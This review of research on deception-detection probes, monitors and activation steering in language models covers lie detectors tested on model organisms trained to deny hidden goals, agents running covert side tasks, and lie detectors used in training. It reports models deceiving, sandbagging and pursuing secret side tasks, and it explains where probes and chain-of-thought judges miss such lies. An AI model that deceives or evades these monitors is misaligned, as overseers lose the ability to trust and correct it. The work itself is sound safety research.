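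The falls in balanced accuracy may be measured from the wrong starting points. Cooney and colleagues describe the prompted figures as coming from the same models, but those figures differ from their per-model results for the two Qwen base models. The DYL probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on these models, well above 0.81, its median over all the models tested. Measured from those two scores, it lost about 25 points instead of 16. The unrelated-questions classifier scored only 0.76 and 0.80, so its fall was smaller than the table suggests.

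Hollinsworth and colleagues later recovered much of the loss with a larger probe trained on far more varied data, reaching a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven organisms made from Qwen 3.6.

### Separating the training from the behaviour

Lies about a user's gender differ from lies about trivia in more than their origin, so a detector could fail on them either because fine-tuning changed the model or because the detector can't detect that kind of denial in any model. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the original system prompts for the gender organisms to Qwen 3.5 27B without any fine-tuning. The prompts made this model behave in much the same way as the organisms.

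| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| DYL probe | 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.96 |

The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier failed even though nobody had trained the model to lie, so fine-tuning can't be the main cause of their failure on this behaviour. The DYL probe still worked, and Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower scores on the trained gender organisms to fine-tuning. They trained a new probe on each organism, so the lower scores can't simply come from using an old probe after fine-tuning had moved the direction.

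The effect of training may be smaller than the overall medians suggest. From the original plots, Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated that the DYL probe had an AUROC of about 0.83 on the trained gender organisms and about 0.74 on the other two groups. In the one setting with a control, training lowered AUROC by 7 to 10 points. Nobody ran the same control for the other five behaviours, so the larger drops there could come from the behaviour, the training or both.

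Fine-tuning also removed the instruction to deny from the context. In the control, the prompt tells the model to deny knowing the user's gender, and the DYL probe may partly detect that instruction. If so, the probe would lose the advantage it has on prompted lies without the instruction, even if the model represented its own lie just as clearly.

### Why the judge has an advantage

The chain-of-thought judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but the experiment favoured it. Fine-tuning had taught these models to write out their hidden beliefs before denying them, and the team discarded any lie whose reasoning did not show the belief. The test therefore left out lies that showed no trace in the reasoning the judge reads, even if a probe might have detected them easily.

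Smith and colleagues had warned about this kind of selection. If researchers identify deception from the chain of thought, they can't tell whether a detector works on deception in general or only on deception that the model puts into words. A more capable model might learn to keep deceptive thoughts out of its written reasoning, or do the necessary thinking without writing anything. Cooney and colleagues did not instruct any model to hide its lies from the judge, so the scores don't measure how well the judge would detect lies from a model that tried to hide them.

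### Limits on what the scores support

Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a lie detector could serve as one moderately informative tool among several in an audit. They think lie detectors are far from being able to support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability below 5% that it has a particular hidden goal.

A rough calculation shows the distance. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has a hidden goal or not, and the model denies having one. Take a detector that catches 32% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it doesn't flag the denial, the probability of a hidden goal falls to

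$$\frac{0.68}{0.68 + 0.98} \approx 0.41$$

To lower that probability to 5%, the detector would have to catch about 95% of lies at the same false positive rate. Asking more questions would have limited benefit, because a detector that misses one lie about a goal will probably miss others about the same goal.

The upward trend with capability covers only prompted lying. All thirteen organisms have 27 billion parameters and come from two closely related base models, so they can't show whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect in larger or more capable models. The organisms also learned from responses to a system prompt, so their lies may resemble prompted lies more closely than lies learned in ordinary training would.

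Finally, nobody trained the model organisms to evade the detectors. Their training taught them to deny their behaviour in words, but it did not reward activations that a probe would classify as honest. Cooney and colleagues propose, as an important next step, contests in which one team trains models to evade the detectors and another tries to catch them.

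## Probes trained on 153,000 examples and tested on the largest open models

Cooney and colleagues trained their Did-You-Lie probe on one kind of lie, wrong answers about which country a city is in. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported training four kinds of probe on far more data, about 153,000 examples. They tested the probes on nine open models, from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen to Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. On the larger models, the probes detected several kinds of falsehood that earlier probes had mostly missed, although some of the tests contain clues other than the falsehood itself.

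### Falsehoods with and without evidence in the text

The team targeted knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes but believes to be false. They accepted three kinds of evidence that the model holds this belief. The conversation may contain clear information against the statement, such as an earlier search result that contradicts it. The model may reliably give a different answer once a pressure to lie is removed. Or its training may have required it to learn that the statement is false.

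The team calls a knowing falsehood contextual if the conversation contains the evidence against it. In one training example, the user pastes a description of a desk lamp with a 150-watt bulb and the assistant then says the bulb is 100 watts, so a careful reader can spot the error. The team calls all other knowing falsehoods introspective. For example, a denial of having a hidden goal can be true from one model and false from another, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

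Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because their labels don't depend on the model, so the same examples can train a probe for any model that understands them. But a probe trained on them may learn to recognise contradictions in a text, which can occur without anyone lying. The team therefore trained mainly on contextual falsehoods and used introspective ones as a test.

### Twenty-eight families of training data

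The dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a falsehood. The conversations are grouped into 28 families that differ in topic or format, and each family has at most 8,000.

Nineteen families, which contain 76% of the conversations, start from existing datasets and add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Each of the two answers can be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. Only the last answer determines the label, so a lie followed by an honest admission counts as honest, and a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie.

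Another five families contain replies that models wrote themselves while playing deception games, under pressure to lie, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The last four cover special cases, such as very long conversations and assistants that misreport a tool's result. Using a stronger model as a judge, the team estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

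Nearly all the text in FIBS comes from models other than the ones probed, and only 5.5% of the conversations include reasoning. FIBS also includes material from MASK and Liars' Bench, which earlier researchers used to test transfer, so neither benchmark is new data for these probes.

More training data helped, but the gains shrank as the training set grew. Going from 39,000 examples to all 153,000 raised AUROC on a test with AI agents for every probe on the three largest models, usually by 0.01 or less. Adding families of examples helped mostly when the training set was small and had few of them. With 6,000 examples, drawing on several families instead of one raised AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 for three of the four probes. With 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

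### Scoring "Yes" against "No"

Earlier probes often flagged honest replies about fraud or fiction because the topic itself raised their scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each conversation twice. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer "Yes." in one copy and "No." in the other, and subtract:

$$c = s(\text{answer that would hide a lie}) - s(\text{answer that would admit it})$$

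Here $s$ is the probe's score. Suppose the probe gives 1 to a false answer and −1 to a true one, but the topic of fraud adds 3 to every score. In an honest conversation about fraud, "Yes." is true and scores 2, while "No." is false and scores 4, so the contrast is 2 − 4 = −2. In a lie about the weather, where nothing is added, "Yes." is false and scores 1, while "No." is true and scores −1, so the contrast is 1 − (−1) = 2. A detector that used only the score for "Yes." would wrongly rank the honest conversation as more deceptive than the lie, but the contrast ranks them correctly.

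In practice the midpoint isn't zero. For one pair of answers from Qwen3.5-397B, the contrast was −0.48 for the dishonest answer and −14.81 for the honest one. The dishonest answer scored much higher, but a developer who flagged only positive values would have missed it.

The team also used the filled-in answers for a check that needs no probe. They compared the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" after the same question, and called the result the self-report score.

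### What each probe reads

All four probes use six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The table gives the number of trainable parameters for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Probe | Tokens | How it combines activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last token | Averages six linear probes, one per layer | 24,582 |
| MLP ensemble | Last token | Averages six small neural networks, one per layer | 6.3 million |
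| Covariance (EFC) | Whole final question and answer | Joins the layers, then uses averages and covariances over tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Whole final question and answer | A small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million |

The covariance probe, which the team adapted from a design by the company Goodfire, compresses the joined activations at token $t$ into a list of 64 numbers, $g_t$. It then computes how these numbers vary together over the $n$ tokens:

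$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(g_t - \bar g)(g_t - \bar g)^{\top}$$

The final score is a weighted sum of features derived from $C$ and of a separate set of averages. Covariance can hold information that an average loses. For example, two replies might each have two tokens with two features, with values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first reply and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the second. Both replies average (0, 0), so a linear probe on the average can't tell them apart, but the covariance between the two features is 1 in the first reply and −1 in the second.

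### Detecting hidden side tasks at different sizes

In the main test, SHADE-Arena, each model worked as an agent on an ordinary task with software tools. In half the runs, its system prompt also told it to complete a side task that the user hadn't asked for. A language model judged when work on the side task began. Every step from then on counted as positive, and all other steps, including those in honest runs, counted as negative. After each step, the team asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and took the contrast between "No." and "Yes."

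AUROC was far lower on the smallest model of each family than on the others. Almost every probe improved with size within Qwen3.5 and within Nvidia's Nemotron-3, and most exceeded 0.90 on the largest models. The share of positive steps flagged at a 1% false positive rate followed a less regular pattern.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Covariance probe | Axial probe |
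|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 2 | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 9 | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 74.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 73.0% | 50.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30 | 3 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120 | 12 | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | 29.1% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the covariance probe flagged 64.5% and the axial probe 61.2%. In Qwen, detection rises steeply up to 27 billion parameters and then stops improving. Model family also matters, since both probes flagged a larger share in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model than in Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nemotron-3 Nano has more total parameters than Qwen3.5-27B but only 3 billion active ones, and its results are closer to those of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

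Each model produced its own runs, so the test data differ with model size. Qwen3.5-2B never completed a main task in the graded scenarios, and the judge found work on the side task in only 66 of its 206 usable side-task runs. A model that barely understands its assignment may not represent the difference between what the user asked for and what it did. Rewording the question also affected small models more, changing a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B and by at most 0.06 on the larger Qwen models.

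The probes have an advantage in this test that they might not have in real use. The secret instruction is in the agent's context, so its effects can reach the activations that the probes read. Counting the steps before the side task began as negatives provides a partial control, because those steps come with the same instruction. A detector that responded only to the instruction would rank positive steps above all honest runs and tie with the earlier steps. For Kimi K3, with 9,482 honest steps and 3,915 earlier ones, its AUROC would be

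$$\frac{9482 + 0.5 \times 3915}{9482 + 3915} \approx 0.85$$

The linear ensemble's AUROC on Kimi K3 was only slightly better, at 0.89. The covariance and axial probes reached 0.98, so they must have detected something more, possibly the side task itself or just how far a run had gone, since later steps are more often positive. A model that developed its own hidden aim would have no such instruction in its context.

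The team also compared the probes with text monitors, which are language models that read each run as text, without the system prompt or the agent's reasoning. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The gap was often wider at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. That range covers this test and a second one, BashArena, which uses system administration tasks. But on Kimi K3's own SHADE-Arena runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of the positive steps, about the same as the covariance probe.

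The comparison with the strongest commercial models is incomplete because they sometimes refused to score the material. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the 21,720 steps from Qwen3.5-397B, including about half of the positive ones. The probes can't refuse, and they cost far less to run than a monitor that reasons about each step.

A false positive rate of 1% per step is still high for a long task. An honest SHADE-Arena run by Qwen3.5-397B has about 31 steps, so if false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{31}$, or 27%. An honest BashArena run has about 78 steps, which gives 54%. False alarms probably cluster in a few runs, which would lower these figures. But the team set the thresholds on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they would on new tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives are a problem for realistic deployment.

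### Whether one direction is enough

On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes on SHADE-Arena were within 0.05 of one another. So one direction per layer, read at a single token, captured most of what the bigger probes could detect. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, at a 1% false positive rate, the linear ensemble flagged more of the positive steps than any other probe, 45.6% compared with 29.1% for the covariance probe.

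Kimi K3 is the exception, with AUROC rising from 0.89 for the linear ensemble to 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.98 for the two probes that use more tokens. The MLP ensemble uses the same activations as the linear one, so its gain suggests that a weighted sum misses part of the signal even at the last token. The further gain could come from the additional tokens, from combining layers, or from both.

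This doesn't prove that deception takes more than one direction in Kimi K3. The linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate the team tried, so a better-trained linear ensemble might close some of the gap. The team also tuned the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and those settings were a poor fit for the MLP ensemble on Kimi K3. A linear probe that read all the tokens and layers together would separate the effect of reading more activations from the effect of combining them non-linearly.

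Similar differences appeared on held-out FIBS conversations. For Qwen3.5-397B, single-layer linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925, while the axial probe reached 0.998. A single direction at the last token works fairly well across 28 families of falsehood, but makes many more errors than the axial probe.

### Answers changed by a hint

To test introspective falsehoods, the team asked each model exam questions and kept those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a note that the answer key marked a different option. If the model switched to that option without mentioning the note, and said it would have given the same answer without the note, they counted the claim as a falsehood. In the main test, they left the model's reasoning, which often discussed the answer key, out of the context.

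From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the axial probe and the self-report score both had AUROCs close to 1. Detection was weakest on Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the two models with the fewest active parameters. With a threshold set on FIBS instead of the test data, the axial probe caught 53 to 97% of the falsehoods on all the other models and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial and covariance probes flagged 20 to 97% of honest answers.

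The probes that read more tokens matched or beat the text monitors. However, the test doesn't fully isolate knowledge that only the model has, because a text monitor may know the correct answer and notice that the model has agreed with a wrong hint.

### Political falsehoods

The team tested the five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3 on 90 of Casademunt and colleagues' questions about politically sensitive subjects in China. A Claude model judged whether each answer contained falsehoods. With the contrast score, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Qwen models of 9 billion parameters or more. On Qwen3.5-2B, AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The self-report score had a lower AUROC than the probes on the larger Qwen models, at most 0.96, but was almost perfect on Kimi K3.

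At a threshold set on FIBS, the gap between the probes on Kimi K3 was much larger. The axial and covariance probes flagged every false answer, while the MLP ensemble flagged 43% and the linear ensemble 17%. None of the probes flagged an honest answer.

These scores cover only answers that the judge rated almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which excluded 81 to 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers for a given model also came from as few as two of the 90 questions, so a probe could score well partly by distinguishing topics. The judge measured only whether an answer was false. The model may have learned the truth in training and the official version later, but nobody checked what it believed about each question.

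### Denials of a hidden goal

The third test used seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a behaviour, and an eighth that the team made. The new model recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denies having this aim. It behaves like the original model with free users. One line in the system prompt indicates whether the user is a business customer or a free user.

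The team asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals that only the other models had. They removed the reasoning, in which the model often states its goal, and trained a separate probe for each model. The last column gives the share of lies caught with a threshold that flags at most 2% of honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Axial probe, lies caught |
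|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gives wrong maths answers in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

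The median AUROC is 0.91 for both methods, so a developer who can read a model's answer probabilities could rank these denials about as well without training a probe. But the two methods fail on different models, so using both might catch more lies than using either one. The other three probes have medians of 0.89 or 0.90, so there is no evidence here that this task needs more than a linear probe.

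With the cloud provider model, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, for whom the denial is arguably true. It still tended to score these denials above the model's other honest answers (AUROC 0.745), so some trace of the goal, or of its topic, seems to remain when the model doesn't act on it. Based on these results, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that if a model has a hidden aim only while playing a particular character, an auditor who talks to it in another setting may find nothing.

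### The mathematics model

The probe may have failed partly because of how the mathematics model words its reasoning. That model tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, while the gender models write that they "know" the user's gender. The team also doubts that the mathematics model holds its hidden belief in this test.

They checked this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The oracle also did worst on this model, where it had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught only 6% of lies. When the team then put a mathematics question and the model's own wrong answer into the conversation before asking about the goal, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

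The example may have reminded the model of its behaviour, as the team suggests, but it also put a wrong answer in the context. A denial of underperforming then contradicts the context, and the probe was trained on 153,000 conversations labelled mostly by that kind of contradiction. The result shows that the probe can detect the denial when the context contains evidence against it. It doesn't establish what the model believed without the example, since treating the lack of a detection as evidence of belief would assume that the probe works.

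### Why the earlier probe did worse on the same models

On the seven models both probes were tested on, Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe had 0.94. In this comparison the axial probe read the denial directly, with no follow-up question, so the contrast score doesn't explain the difference. The model's reasoning was also in the context, so many of the denials contradicted something the model had just written. With the reasoning removed and the contrast score added, the axial probe's median on the seven models was 0.90.

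The type of probe explains part of the gap. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 in the four deeper layers. They did no better than the earlier probe at the worst of these layers and scored 0.11 higher at the best. We can't credit all of that 0.11 to the extra data, because the two studies also used different questions and different honest answers for comparison, and Cooney and colleagues averaged over two base models.

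The choice of metric makes the progress look larger still. Cooney and colleagues emphasised balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, where their probe had a median of 0.65. The axial probe, with the reasoning removed, caught a median of 40% of lies at a false positive rate of at most 2%, for a balanced accuracy of about

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.98}{2} = 0.69$$

The comparison is rough because the thresholds come from different data. It suggests that the new probes are much better at ranking lies above honest responses than at detecting lies when few false alarms are allowed.

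### Using a lie detector in training, from 1 to 405 billion parameters

Developers could also use lie detectors to decide which answers a model learns from. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In its version of preference learning, a reward model learns to predict which answers labellers prefer, and the main model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If a cheap labeller can't spot a convincing lie, the main model learns to lie.

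In the team's method, a linear probe reads every answer before labelling. Answers it flags go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers a successful lie to the truth. The team simulated both. The chance that the truthful answer wins is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

with a reward of 1 for the truth, 2 for a lie that the probe misses and −1 for one it flags. A missed lie wins 73% of the time and a flagged one 12%. If the probe catches 99% of lies, a lie wins about 13% of comparisons overall, compared with 36% if it catches only 60%.

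After training with a probe set to catch 99% of lies, the 1-billion-parameter model gave deceptive answers that escaped detection 34% of the time, compared with 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The team used the same datasets, learning rates, batch sizes, number of passes through the data and loss functions for every model. They also adjusted a penalty during training so that every model drifted about equally far from its starting point, with a KL divergence near 0.15. The 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single run, but at high detection rates the decline in undetected deception with model size remains significant without it.

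Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute much of the drop in deception to the larger models already being less deceptive after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The drop doesn't mean that lies became easier to detect in larger models. The team fixed the share of lies caught, so a better probe would produce fewer false alarms, and these did fall with model size. All five models are dense, so the trend may not hold for mixture-of-experts models.

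The rate of false alarms also depended on the probe's training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their own summary that, at a detection rate of 90%, a probe trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7 to 14% of honest answers in Llama and 43 to 67% in Qwen models. False alarms on that scale would send much of the honest text to the expert and remove the savings. Every lie in the study contradicted information in the prompt, so a text monitor could have spotted it.

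A weak detector can do harm in this role. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which introduced the method, notes that lying is still the model's best strategy if the detector misses the lie and the cheap labeller likes it. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, reports that poor detectors led to models that were deceptive in over 80% of their responses. The newer study uses the probe only to label data, never as a direct reward, which lowers the pressure on the model to change its activations to evade the probe.

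### Probes in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published work on activation probes for deployed models, aimed at catching misuse by users. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a defence against jailbreaks. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe its probe as one that combines activations from several layers and updates its score as the text arrives. Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini focuses on keeping them reliable on long inputs. Both projects show that probes can be practical for commercial models, but they don't show that such probes can detect when those models lie.

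## Steering strength and side effects as models grow

Steering changes a model's activations and therefore every later step of the computation, whereas a probe only reads them. A developer who steers a large model therefore has to know how strongly to steer and what else will change. Researchers disagree about whether steering gets weaker as models grow, partly because there is no natural unit for comparing steering strength across models.

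### Refusal steering in three Llama 2 models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They used multiple-choice questions in which a user asks for help with something harmful, such as stealing money, and the model picks either a refusal or an offer of help. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for refusals and for offers. They then added or subtracted this vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed.

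The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues describe the decline with the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\, e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the largest effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions.

| Model | Exponential term | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.000 | 0.08 |

Nearly all of the fall in the effect happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The exponential curve has three adjustable numbers and the study has three models, so the curve can pass through all three points whether or not the effect decays exponentially. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, it predicts a change in probability of more than 1, which is impossible. It predicts the same effect for a trillion-parameter model as for the 70B one, but only because exponential decay levels off.

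Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional layers of a larger model weaken the steering vector's effect. Measuring that effect as a change in probability could produce the same decline. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 in two models. If the first refuses with probability 0.80 when unsteered, the probability falls to 0.60. If the second starts at 0.95, it falls only to 0.87. Steering looks less than half as effective in the second model because that model was already more likely to refuse.

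Another sign of such a ceiling is that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it in all three of the study's models. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already moved the models close to maximum refusal. The 70B model can still be steered towards refusal, since Arditi and colleagues made it refuse harmless requests by adding the full difference in means at every token.

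### What one unit of steering means

Another possible cause of the decline is the length of the steering vector relative to the activations. If one model's activations have length 100 and another's have length 400, adding a vector of length 20 moves the first model's activations by 20% of their length and the second's by 5%. The length of a difference-in-means vector also varies from model to model.

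Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared the length of steering vectors with the length of activations in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The vectors were 12 to 27% as long as the activations, with no clear relation to model size. Adding the unscaled vector therefore changed the activations by more than twice as large a proportion in one model as in another. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the differences within that model, so its length relative to the activations could still vary between models.

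Wu and colleagues instead set the push as a fraction $c$ of the activation's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\, \hat d$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1. With $c$ = 0.2, the push is 20% of the activation's length in every model.

Steering at the same fraction of activation length can still affect models differently, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) set strengths in a similar way and looked for the strongest push at which a model still wrote coherent text. Depending on the behaviour, the limit was 0.8 to 6% of the activation's length in Gemma 3 4B, 2 to 10% in Gemma 3 12B, and 30 to 80% in Qwen2.5 7B. A 20% push would therefore leave Qwen's text coherent but make either Gemma model's text incoherent. One possible reason is that a few very large entries account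 for most of the length of Gemma's activations but matter little to these behaviours.

### Concept steering from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues studied steering towards 24 concepts, such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. They computed the difference in means between sentences about the concept and neutral sentences, and added it while the model read a neutral prompt. The effect is the change in

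$$\log p(\text{target words}) - \log p(\text{control words})$$

For Paris, the target words include "Eiffel" and the control words concern Tokyo. A concept passes if its direction raises the difference between target and control words, the control concept's direction lowers it, and random directions do neither.

Steering seemed to get steadily stronger across the Qwen3 series in tests that added unscaled vectors at a fixed layer and measured only the probability of the first target token. In tests that normalised the strength but kept a fixed layer, two thirds of the way through each model, the pass rate seemed to collapse. Neither result was reliable, because the same layer and strength may suit some models better than others.

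Wu and colleagues therefore chose the layer and strength separately for each model, from 15 combinations. They divided the concepts into four groups, chose the combination that worked best on three of them, and measured its effect on the fourth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. Choosing and testing on the same concepts would have favored combinations that worked well by chance.

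| Model | Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | Pass rate, chosen on other concepts | Effect, chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that they detected no trend, but they do not claim that size makes no difference.

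Even that interval is probably too narrow. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, but effects in neighbouring models differ by as much as 10. If we treat the five models as the sample, the interval runs from about −3.7 to 4.3. A second analysis in the same paper gives the same slope with an interval from −2.87 to 4.05, eight times as wide as the first. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the prompts would normally make an interval at most 1.4 times as wide. An interval as wide as the second includes both a fall of about two thirds and a tenfold rise between the smallest and largest models.

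In the second analysis, with unscaled vectors and a fixed layer but with the difference between target and control words as the measure, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62. The steady growth in the first results therefore came from the combination of unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and the first-token measure. Unscaled vectors can distort a comparison, but this experiment doesn't show that they caused the trend by themselves.

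Wu and colleagues also steered larger models, using only two layers and three strengths and storing the weights at lower precision.

| Family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B) | 4.5 (70B) |
| Qwen3 | 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B) | 4.9 (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 21.0 (9B) | 22.9 (27B) |

Steering worked in every model, including Qwen2.5 72B, where the effect was 7.1. Even in Llama, where the effect was 4.5, steering multiplied the odds of the target words over the control words by about 90. But in Llama and Qwen3, the effect in the largest model was less than half the effect in the next smaller one. Precision is an unlikely cause, since the effect in the 32B model was 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at another. The shorter list of settings could have missed the best strength, though it included the depth selected for every smaller Qwen3 model, 80%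 of the way through. Steering may weaken above 14 billion parameters in some families, but Wu and colleagues draw no conclusion about size from these models.

### Why some concepts and layers respond

Steering can also look stronger in a larger model because that model represents the concept better. Billa (2026) tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. If the correct next word already ranks first, the concept is in a form that the output step can use.

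The output step is roughly linear. If we write it as $C$, then adding a direction $d$ to an activation $h$ gives

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

So steering raises the probability of a word if the output step, applied to the steering direction $d$ alone, favours that word. Across 24 families of simple concepts, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a particular continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77, while steering on whether a number is odd or even typically had almost no effect.

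Billa then compared five of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The average effect of steering rose from 0.011 to 0.037, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 before levelling off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Billa did not scale the vectors, so part of this rise could come from differences in units between models. But logit-lens accuracy, which involves no steering, also roughly doubled, from 0.055 to 0.118, so at least some of the growth seems to come from the larger models having learned the concepts better.

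The best layer to steer also depends on the behaviour. Billa could redirect answers from London to Paris at a late layer of two small models, but not at the middle layer. Steering worked best at 80% depth for Wu and colleagues' concepts, and at about 40% for refusal in Llama 2. Late layers are a good place to raise the probability of particular words, such as "Paris". In Ali and colleagues' questions, the model still needs further layers to determine which answer letter stands for refusing. A trend with model size found for naming cities may therefore not hold for refusal.

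### Unrelated traits and harmful requests

Steering can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models towards or away from nine traits other than refusal, including sycophancy, openness, concern for survival and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both alone and with each of two simple jailbreak prompts, and had a language model judge whether each answer was unsafe.

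The share of unsafe answers rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. The table shows the average size of the change in the four Qwen2.5 models, in percentage points, across all traits and strengths.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompt A | Jailbreak prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
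| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible. The results support this for prompt B, but for prompt A the change is largest in the 14B model, and for plain requests it doesn't grow with size.

Some of the trend could come from units, because they added unscaled vectors with the same multipliers in every model. Suppose that a steering vector $v$ affects refusal only through its component along the refusal direction $\hat r$. With multiplier $m$, the change is then

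$$\Delta \approx k\, m\, \lVert v \rVert \cos(v, \hat r)$$

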